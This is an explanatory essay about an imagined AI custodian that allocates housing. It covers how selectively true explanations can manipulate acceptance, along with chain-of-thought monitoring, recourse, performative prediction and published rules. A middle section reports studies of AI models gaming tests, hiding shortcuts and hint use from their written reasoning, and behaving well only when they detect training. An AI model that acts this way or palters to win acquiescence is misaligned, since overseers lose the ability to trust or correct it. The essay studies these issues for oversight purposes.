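P(serves | on the map) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

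A 50 percent chance that the refusal serves them is just enough for people to accept it, so all 60 people with houses on the map do. The other 40 now know that the refusal does not serve them, and they appeal. The custodian has doubled the number who accept the refusal, from 30 to 60, without saying anything false. People may know exactly how it chose what to tell them, and every probability they assign is correct. On average they still think that 30 percent of refusals serve the person refused, because 60 put the chance at 50 percent and 40 at zero.

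The explanation doesn't help people, because 30 in 100 make the wrong choice with or without it. Without it, all 100 would have appealed, including 30 who were better off staying where they were. With it, 30 people accept a refusal that is bad for them. If the explanation had been complete, nobody would have made the wrong choice.

The custodian can't win over more than 60 people, because even one more bad refusal would bring the chance below half. In general, the largest share that can acquiesce is the share of decisions that serve people, divided by the certainty they demand. If people demand more, the custodian has to tell them more:

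| Certainty people demand | People who acquiesce | Those whom the refusal does not serve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

People might demand less certainty if appeals were slow or rarely succeeded, so a custodian could also win acquiescence by making appeals tiresome.

A real custodian would need a fact that applies to the good and bad refusals in the right proportions. A custodian that knew thousands of facts about every request could probably find one, and people would be less likely than the judge to realise why it had chosen that fact. If they wrongly assumed that the map covered only houses where a refusal would serve them, they would be too confident. The custodian could then persuade more people by choosing a fact that applied to more of the bad refusals.

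### Reasons for a custodian to be honest

All this assumes that the custodian wants people to accept its decisions. If it cared about how their lives went, it would want appeals from the 70 people it had wrongly refused, because those appeals would show it its mistakes. It would also want people to know its real reasons so that they could respond to them. If it was worried about flooding but told a man that the problem was a shortage of hospital beds, he would have no reason to mention that he planned to build his house on stilts.

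Such a custodian would also lose little persuasive power by being honest. When Costello and colleagues told their model to use only truthful arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at refuting them. A custodian that was usually right could therefore persuade people without lying, and would need deception mainly for its worst decisions.

Even a selfish custodian might have reason to make itself credible. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose reports affect how much a firm invests. If the bank is weak, its reports persuade the firm less, because the firm no longer takes them at face value. Suppose people know that the custodian doctors a random half of its explanations so that they always say the refusal serves the person. The refusal serves 15 of the 50 people who get a doctored explanation and 15 of the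 other 50, who are all told the truth. Everyone in the first group and 15 people in the second hear that the refusal serves them, and this is true for 30 of those 65, or 46 percent. Because that is less than half, nobody acquiesces, and the custodian loses all 60 of the people it could have won over with the flood map.

This gives it a reason not to lie, but no reason to tell people everything. The custodian with the flood map never lied and always did what people expected. Its method worked because it had a reputation for truthfulness.

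A custodian whose decisions usually served people might be tempted to say nothing. If 80 of its 100 refusals served the people it refused, and people accepted any refusal they thought at least 50 percent likely to serve them, everyone would accept without an explanation. Telling the other 20 the truth would only produce appeals. A custodian that cared about those 20 would tell them anyway, but outsiders might struggle to distinguish a custodian with nothing to hide from one that was withholding the truth.

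A custodian might also lie out of kindness. Suppose it refuses the man's move because it expects him to become lonely and start drinking. It might blame the floods instead because it thinks the truth would hurt him. A human friend might worry that he would find out, but a custodian that could predict him well enough would run less risk of this. People would therefore need it to value honesty as well as their welfare, and they would need a way to check whether it did.

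### What models write and what they do

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to offer a way to see why a model acts as it does. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that this misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

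An AI's chain of thought is often informative. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on an AI that quit its tests early so it would appear to have passed. A monitor that saw only the AI's actions caught 60 percent of these tricks, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent.

But a model can also leave out what influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' reasoning mentioned hints about the answer that researchers had slipped into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News.

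This test uses the same calculation as a test of a ritual. Suppose a model picks answer B on 10 of 100 questions without a hint, and on 60 of the same 100 when a hint points to B. Then ΔP is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, so the hint strongly affects the model's answers. If the model's explanations never mention the hint, they are not faithful, however sensible they sound. Researchers can find this out without understanding how the model works, as long as they can change its input.

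Trying to correct what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable account of what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

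Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was disappearing. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run that did not expose the reasoning to the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less often. Similarly, in the OpenAI research, penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but did not end it, and the model stopped mentioning that it cheated.

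People under a custodian could make this mistake without meaning to. Suppose they complain whenever it admits that it refused a request partly to save money, but accept refusals on grounds of safety. If the custodian learns from complaints, it may learn to talk about safety while still giving money as much weight and making the same decisions. To avoid this, people would have to complain only about the decision, not about the custodian's honesty in explaining it. That would be hard for someone who had just lost a home by the sea.

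The chain of thought may also become less useful as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people catch an AI doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it do some of its thinking outside the usual written steps, where nobody could read it as text.

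Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. The blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes measurements taken while Anthropic was training a model. Internal activity associated with desperation rose before the model began to cheat on a task and fell after the cheating succeeded. Such measurements could reveal a problem when the written reasoning looked innocent. But researchers have to recognise what a pattern of activity stands for, which would be harder if a custodian used ideas that no human has.

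### Evidence that the custodian does not control

Researchers can test today's models because they control what the models see. Anthropic's researchers decided which questions contained hints, and Costello and colleagues had another company's AI check 95,707 statements against the internet, which the tested model did not control. A custodian might instead control what people see. If it ran the archives, the telephone network, the weather stations and the software that auditors use, everything people knew about its decisions would have passed through it first.

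Such evidence could be worthless even if there was a great deal of it. Suppose the man thinks it equally likely that the danger of floods on the coast is real and that the custodian invented it. If the danger is real, the tide gauge in the harbour has a 60 percent chance of recording a dangerous tide this winter. If it is not, the chance is 10 percent. How far a dangerous reading should change his mind depends on the ratio of these chances:

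odds afterwards = odds before × P(reading | real) / P(reading | invented)

The odds that the danger is real were 1 to 1. A dangerous reading raises them to 6 to 1, so he should now be about 86 percent sure that it is. But if the custodian runs the gauge and would report a dangerous tide whether or not the danger is real, the chance of that report is 100 percent in both cases. The ratio of the two chances is then 1, and he should be no surer than before. Ten more gauges wouldn't help if the custodian ran those too.

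Someone who relies on an AI custodian for information about the tides would gain more from one gauge the custodian couldn't alter than from any number of explanations. The gauge might also make the explanations better. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) examines how people behave when they want to influence someone who has other sources of information. When lying or hiding something has a downside for them, another source can lead each of them to reveal more. For example, a lie about the tides achieves less if the gauge is likely to expose it, so lying is less often worthwhile.

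Adding another source can also leave the listener worse off. Kartik and colleagues show that this can happen when hiding information takes no effort but providing proof does, because each source may leave that effort to the others. A custodian might stop publishing its flood calculations once a group of amateurs began to publish theirs, even though its own were much better. People who set up independent checks would therefore also have to insist that the custodian keep explaining its decisions.

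Auditors could adapt the test with hints to check whether the custodian's stated reasons were the real ones. Suppose it says that past complaints play no part in who may move. The auditors take the records of 100 families with no complaints, add an old complaint to a copy of each, and give all 200 records to a copy of the custodian. If it refuses 60 of the families with a complaint and 40 of the same families without one, complaints affect its decisions, contrary to its explanation. Nobody has to follow its reasoning, so the test would work even if that reasoning was far beyond human understanding.

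The copy would have to be exact, though, and unable to tell that the families are part of a test. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* warns that an AI that can recognise when its developers are training it to behave well may learn to follow the rules only then. A custodian that provided for everyone would know which families exist and who had complained, so it could easily spot an altered record. Auditors would have to withhold that knowledge from the copy, which might then decide differently from the original.

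Checking real decisions would avoid that problem, as long as the custodian didn't know in advance which ones the auditors would choose. If one explanation in 50 is false, and auditors can recognise a false one when they investigate it, they will find at least one in a random sample of 100 about 87 percent of the time. If the custodian knows which 100 they will pick, it can make sure those are true. The auditors would have to choose the sample with physical dice and visit the houses and roads themselves.

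Other AI systems could do some of this checking. In Costello's experiments, a copy of the model that had misled people corrected them, because the researchers had instructed it to. But a copy of the custodian might share its aims and repeat its false explanations. An AI from different developers would be a better check if it had its own sources of information. Otherwise it could only compare the custodian's explanations with the custodian's own records, which would match even if the explanations were false.

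If every channel ran through the custodian, people could rely only on what they saw for themselves and what they told each other face to face. They could notice that the coast road had stayed dry for ten winters. Two neighbours could discover that the custodian had told one of them the hospital was full and the other, on the same day, that it had room. Such checks would catch careless lies, but a custodian far smarter than people would probably not be careless, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) would leave no contradictions to find.

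People would therefore need independent checks before they came to depend on the custodian for everything. For example, if they had already built a tide gauge and learned to read it, they could use it to check whether the custodian was exaggerating the danger of floods. If they waited until they doubted the custodian, they might have to ask it to build the gauge.

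## Would stable, published rules work better than reasons given case by case?

An explanation can be honest and pass every check, yet stop being true once people act on it. Suppose a custodian gives garden plots to people who are likely to look after them, and has noticed that applicants who own gardening tools usually do. It truthfully tells everyone it refuses that they would have got a plot if they had owned tools, so they all buy some. Owning tools is now a poor sign of who will look after a plot, so the custodian stops considering it and refuses the same people again.

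*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit. But if parents found out, they could fill an attic with unread books. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people make it their goal.

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the school publishes its rule and families then decide whether meeting it is worth the expense. Suppose that pupils from homes with at least 100 books do well, and that a family would buy up to 40 books to get its child in. If the school requires 100 books, it will also admit pupils from homes that started with as few as 60. If it requires 140, only families that started with at least 100 will qualify. The school then admits the right pupils, but a family with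 100 books has to buy 40 more that it doesn't need.

The school could keep its rule secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. If a custodian kept its rules secret, people would also invent their own theories about how it decides, as the Uber drivers did.

### Advice that stops working

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many rejected applicants follow the advice they receive. In its example, a firm's model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A rejected applicant could earn the degree, which teaches programming, or install a tool that produces fake GitHub activity every day. If many people choose the tool, the firm's next model will learn to ignore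 GitHub activity.

The same thing happens with the garden plots. Suppose the custodian grants plots to any group in which at least 60 percent of people would look after them. 80 of the 100 applicants with tools would, but only 20 of the 100 without tools. If everyone without tools buys them, only half of the 200 tool owners would look after a plot, so the custodian refuses them all, including the 80 good gardeners who had tools from the start. If it had instead recommended a gardening course that turned 70 of the applicants without tools into good gardeners, it could have given plots to everyone who took the course.

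König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice. Ordinary counterfactual explanations often stopped working once many people had followed them, as did advice from a method that considers causes but aims only to change the prediction. Advice that aimed to make applicants better qualified kept working under a wide range of conditions. By this reasoning, once everybody had an office plant, Tom's plant wouldn't even lead the AI system to predict a higher salary for him.

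Advice can also fail because the system changes for some other reason. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, show that updating a model on new data can invalidate earlier advice, and that advice that takes less effort to follow tends to be less likely to stay valid. For example, the custodian might tell a family with 10 points to wait two years to reach the 12 they need for a larger flat, then refuse them again because it has since raised the requirement to 13. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that allows for such changes. The custodian might tell the family to wait three years instead, but then they would wait an extra year even if the requirement never rose.

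*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that this puts the burden on applicants. It argues that developers should choose updated models partly by how well those models keep earlier advice valid. A custodian could go further and judge each family by the rule that applied when the family received its advice.

That promise would be hard to keep if there were too few flats. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that advice can fail even if the scoring never changes, because the people who follow it compete with one another. Suppose a custodian gives ten flats a year to the ten families with the most points, and the tenth family has 12. The custodian tells 20 refused families that 12 points would have been enough. If all 20 have exactly 12 points the next year, at least half will miss out.

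Jabbari's method chooses whom to advise and what score they should aim for. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a program that learns to predict how its recommendations will change the competition. A custodian could presumably do both very well. But its advice to one family might then be sound only because it had told other families something different, and neighbours who compared the advice they got could suspect favouritism.

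### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this sort of problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who showed that a public forecast can still come true if people's response to it is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon published similar work the same year.

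Suppose the custodian announces that it will grant a share *x* of this year's requests for larger flats. It has a limited number of flats, and more people apply when *x* is high, so the share it actually grants is 0.8 − 0.5*x*.

| Share announced | Share granted |
|---|---|
| 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |

The announcement is true only if *x* = 0.8 − 0.5*x*, which gives *x* = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a number exists for any continuous response. The share the custodian grants can't be below an announcement of 0 percent or above an announcement of 100 percent. If the share changes without a jump as the announcement rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

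The custodian could find the number by announcing each year the share it had granted the year before. Starting from 80 percent, it would announce 40, 60, 50, 55 and 52.5 percent, halving its error each time. This works only if people don't react too strongly. If announcing a share *x* led the custodian to grant 1.25 − 1.5*x* (within the limits of 0 and 1), the only true announcement would be 50 percent. Starting from 60 percent, the custodian would announce 35, 72.5 and then about 16 percent, moving further from 50 percent each year. It would instead have to work out in advance how people would respond.

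Even a custodian trying to be accurate might not announce the true number. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can score better with a forecast that its own announcement makes slightly wrong. In the first example, suppose someone scores the custodian on each request by the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The custodian would do best to announce 52.5 percent and grant 53.75 percent of requests. The gain is tiny and arises because outcomes are easier to predict when they are further from 50–50.

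Consider a man who always does the opposite of what the custodian forecasts. If it announces that he will go to the beach on Saturday, he stays at home. Announcing a probability doesn't help. Suppose he goes whenever the announced chance of his going is below 50 percent and stays at home otherwise. Any announcement then makes him certain either to go or to stay, and the announced chance is wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply, because his response jumps at 50 percent. The custodian might still forecast him correctly if it kept the forecast sealed until Sunday, but then nobody could use it to plan for Saturday.

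In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that forecasters can, in a sense, get around such jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. If the custodian tossed a coin each week to decide whether to announce 49 or 51 percent, the man would go to the beach about half the time, matching the average forecast. But the forecasts would be useless to anyone who took them at face value, and someone who knew his habit could predict him perfectly by reversing them. Perdomo warns that forecasts can match outcomes on average without explaining any of the variation in those outcomes.

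The custodian could avoid the difficulty by telling the man what would follow from each choice, rather than predicting which he will make. "If you catch the nine o'clock bus, you will be at the beach by ten" can be true whether or not he catches it. Similarly, a published rule such as "Every family with 12 points gets a larger flat" stays true however people respond, provided there are enough flats. If there are only ten, the custodian can promise them to the ten families with the most points, but then no family knows whether its own points will be enough.

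### A world that works by better rules

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough that people can use them to steer their own lives. He takes the idea partly from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. Although later judges should know more than earlier ones, following precedent makes the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. On this view, a judge shouldn't act like an engineer and try to find the best possible outcome in each case.

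One reader of the essay adds that precedent discourages favouritism. If a likeable driver carelessly hits someone loathsome, a judge may be tempted to let the driver off. A judge whose ruling will bind later courts has more reason to ask what the rule should be for careless drivers in general. Similarly, people would have less reason to think a custodian was punishing them for an old complaint if it were bound by its own rules.

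Yudkowsky worries about help that is so strong that people's choices stop affecting what happens to them. He imagines an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. By one reckoning, he has earned nearly all of the money himself. But if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the full million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does:

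| Policy | He earns $999,750 | He earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Make up the difference | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always give $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The second AI gives him far more help, but his work also makes a real difference of $999,750. With the first AI, his work makes no difference to how much he ends up with, though it would look to him as if it did, and honest bookkeeping could not reveal this illusion of control.

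Yudkowsky expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god. They don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, he argues, because they understand it and know that it makes no exceptions for individuals. He offers no evidence for this, but it fits the idea that uncertainty about a decision-maker encourages rituals. If a custodian considered each request on its merits, a note of thanks could conceivably sway it, so writing one would be reasonable, but the note couldn't change a decision made under a fixed rule about household size and waiting time.

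Stable rules would not be enough by themselves, however. The weather also follows fixed laws, yet people have prayed for rain for thousands of years. Gravity is different because people can easily predict what it will do. To discourage superstition, a custodian's rules would probably have to be simple, closer to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' two-fact formula than to their eight-fact one.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background, and disappears when people no longer need it. But he calls this only his own preference, and thinks programmers shouldn't build their preferences into an AI. He wants the AI to act on the values humanity would reach after careful reflection, and people might decide they would rather have more help and less control.

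### What fixed rules would cost

A custodian that binds itself to a rule will sometimes have to make a decision it knows is worse than another it could make. In the town where a simple rule matched 95 percent of 200 housing decisions a year, keeping strictly to the rule would mean a worse decision for about 10 families. In return, there would be no exceptions for people to build false theories on. That trade-off might be good for housing, but it would be terrible for medicines if 10 in every 200 patients got the wrong drug. A custodian might therefore do better to use fixed rules for some decisions and its own judgement for others.

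Another reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that helpful rules could be simple, and feared they would be so complicated that people would in effect be living under an alien mind. A partial answer in the discussion was that judges also think in complicated ways, but people can predict them by thinking in similar ways. That would work less well for a custodian, which might consider things that never occur to people.

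Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems already fail his test, since nobody can know all the regulations. One suggestion in the discussion is that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, that would allow about seven million words. Hardly anyone could remember that much or use it to plan a life, so the limit would have to be far stricter.

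Published rules would also encourage people to game them. If a larger household earned more points, a family might register a cousin who lived elsewhere. Years of waiting would be harder to fake, provided the custodian kept good records. If the custodian had to change a rule, people who had learned the old one might also be slow to adjust.

A custodian might also publish a rule and secretly make exceptions. One reader suspects that lawmakers keep laws complicated to hide advantages for their supporters. A simple rule makes some exceptions easy to catch. A family with 12 points that doesn't get its flat knows something is wrong without having to understand the custodian's reasoning or wait for an auditor.

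Secret favours would be harder to notice. A family that got a flat with only 9 points would have no reason to complain, and its neighbours wouldn't know its score. The custodian wouldn't have to refuse anyone with 12 points, because it could say that no flat was free yet. To catch these favours, people would need a public list of every empty flat and every family's points, which would reduce their privacy.

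### Warnings without reasons

A custodian could also tell people what is about to happen without giving a reason or a rule. Zookeepers and farmers can do this for animals, which can't follow an explanation. *Effects of predictability on the welfare of captive animals* (Bassett and Buchanan-Smith, 2007) reviews studies of events that come at regular times or after a reliable signal. In one experiment, rats preferred signalled electric shocks to unsignalled ones, even when the signalled shocks were four to nine times longer and two to three times stronger.

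One explanation is that the signal lets animals know when they are safe. A rat can relax whenever there is no tone, but only if a tone comes before every shock. Watters and Krebs (2019), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Welfare of Animals with Equivocal and Reliable Cues*, define a reliable cue more loosely, as one that the event consistently follows, even if the event sometimes happens without it. A warning like that from a custodian would let people prepare for a road closure, but without a warning, they couldn't assume that the road would stay open.

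Rimpley and Buchanan-Smith (2013), in *Reliably signalling a startling husbandry event improves welfare of zoo-housed capuchins*, tested a signal with 12 monkeys at Edinburgh Zoo. The monkeys could hear metal doors whenever keepers moved around nearby, but a keeper entered their indoor enclosure on only 28 of the 76 occasions the researchers recorded. After hearing a door, the monkeys scratched themselves more, watched the keepers' areas more, and made more jerky movements. The keepers then began knocking three seconds before they entered, and the monkeys had two weeks to learn the signal.

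Once the knocking began, the monkeys scratched less and watched less after door sounds. Jerky movements also became less common, but the drop was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers observed each monkey for one day before the change and one day after, without a comparison group, so something else that changed over the summer could have contributed.

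Signals don't always calm animals. In *The effects of predictability in daily husbandry routines on captive rhesus macaques*, Gottlieb, Coleman and McCowan (2013) rang a different doorbell before each kind of daily event for 39 monkeys that lived alone. The monkeys took less notice of activity outside the room, but they reacted strongly to the bells and showed more stress during the events. They no longer reacted badly to the bells when the events also came at the same time every day. Bassett and Buchanan-Smith found that animals generally choose predictable shocks, but studies of stress hormones and stomach ulcers have had mixed results on whether predictable shocks are less stressful.

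An unreliable signal may be worse than none. Bassett and Buchanan-Smith describe an experiment by Carlstead in which a bell announced food reliably to some pigs and unreliably to others. The pigs with the unreliable bell fought more, mainly after unexpected noises, which they seemed to treat as possible signs of food. If a custodian's warnings were often wrong, people might start to look for signs in things unrelated to its decisions.

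None of these studies can show what the animals believed. A monkey that scratches less may have no idea why the keeper is coming in. Predictability also doesn't necessarily prevent rituals, since Skinner's pigeons developed them even though food usually came at regular intervals.

Suppose a custodian sounded a chime one week before it closed any road. A woman who heard it could plan her journeys and worry less in the weeks without a chime, but she might still believe that a neighbour's complaint had caused a closure. She could get a perfect score on a test that asked her to predict closures, because she would hear the chime before each one. To find her false belief, someone would have to ask her whether the road would still have closed if the neighbour had never complained.

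### One refusal, three disclosures

Suppose the man asked to move to a house that stands two metres above the sea, and the custodian refused. It could tell him that the risk of flooding was too high, which is a reason. It could point to a published rule that nobody may move into a house less than three metres above the sea. Or it could make a plain statement that nothing he had done affected the decision. Each would prevent some false beliefs and invite others:

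| Disclosure | False beliefs it could prevent | False beliefs it could invite |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The custodian is punishing him for a complaint | Flood risk decides every request to move |
| Rule | An apology or a ritual could get him this house | Any house above three metres is open to him |
| Plain statement | His complaint, or the way he asked, counted against him | Nothing he does can ever make a difference |

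The plain statement deals most directly with superstition, but it is hard to word truthfully. The man's choice of a low house did matter, because the custodian would have let him move to the town on the cliff. If he took the statement literally, he might give up on the coast. The custodian would do better to say that the man's past complaints and the way he asked had no effect. Even then, he wouldn't know what did have an effect, and he might decide that the custodian had favoured someone else.

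The reason helps him predict the custodian's answers to his neighbours, but he has to guess how far it applies. Using it, he predicted 13 of the 20 answers correctly. If all six coastal refusals involved houses below three metres, the rule would let him be sure of those six. The rule doesn't cover the other 14 requests, but if he guessed that the custodian would grant them all, he would get nine right, for a total of 15. The plain statement wouldn't help him predict any of the answers.

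The rule gives him only two more correct answers than the reason does, and the numbers are invented. It may matter more that the rule lets him tell which decisions he knows and which he doesn't. He can measure whether a house is below three metres, but he can't tell whether its flood risk is "too high" until the custodian decides. People tend to read too much into explanations, though, so he might still assume that every house above three metres was open to him unless the custodian told him otherwise.

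The rule might also tempt him to pile up earth until a survey put his house at three metres. The custodian would have no reason to object if the earth kept the water out. But if it only raised the measurement, the custodian would have to rewrite the rule, and the next person to follow the old one would find that it no longer applied.

None of the experiments on explained AI systems described so far compared these three disclosures. A researcher could give each disclosure to a different group, then ask people to predict new decisions, say how sure they were, and choose whether to pay a small amount for a useless ritual before their next request. The payment choice would matter because someone could predict every decision correctly and still pay for the ritual just in case.
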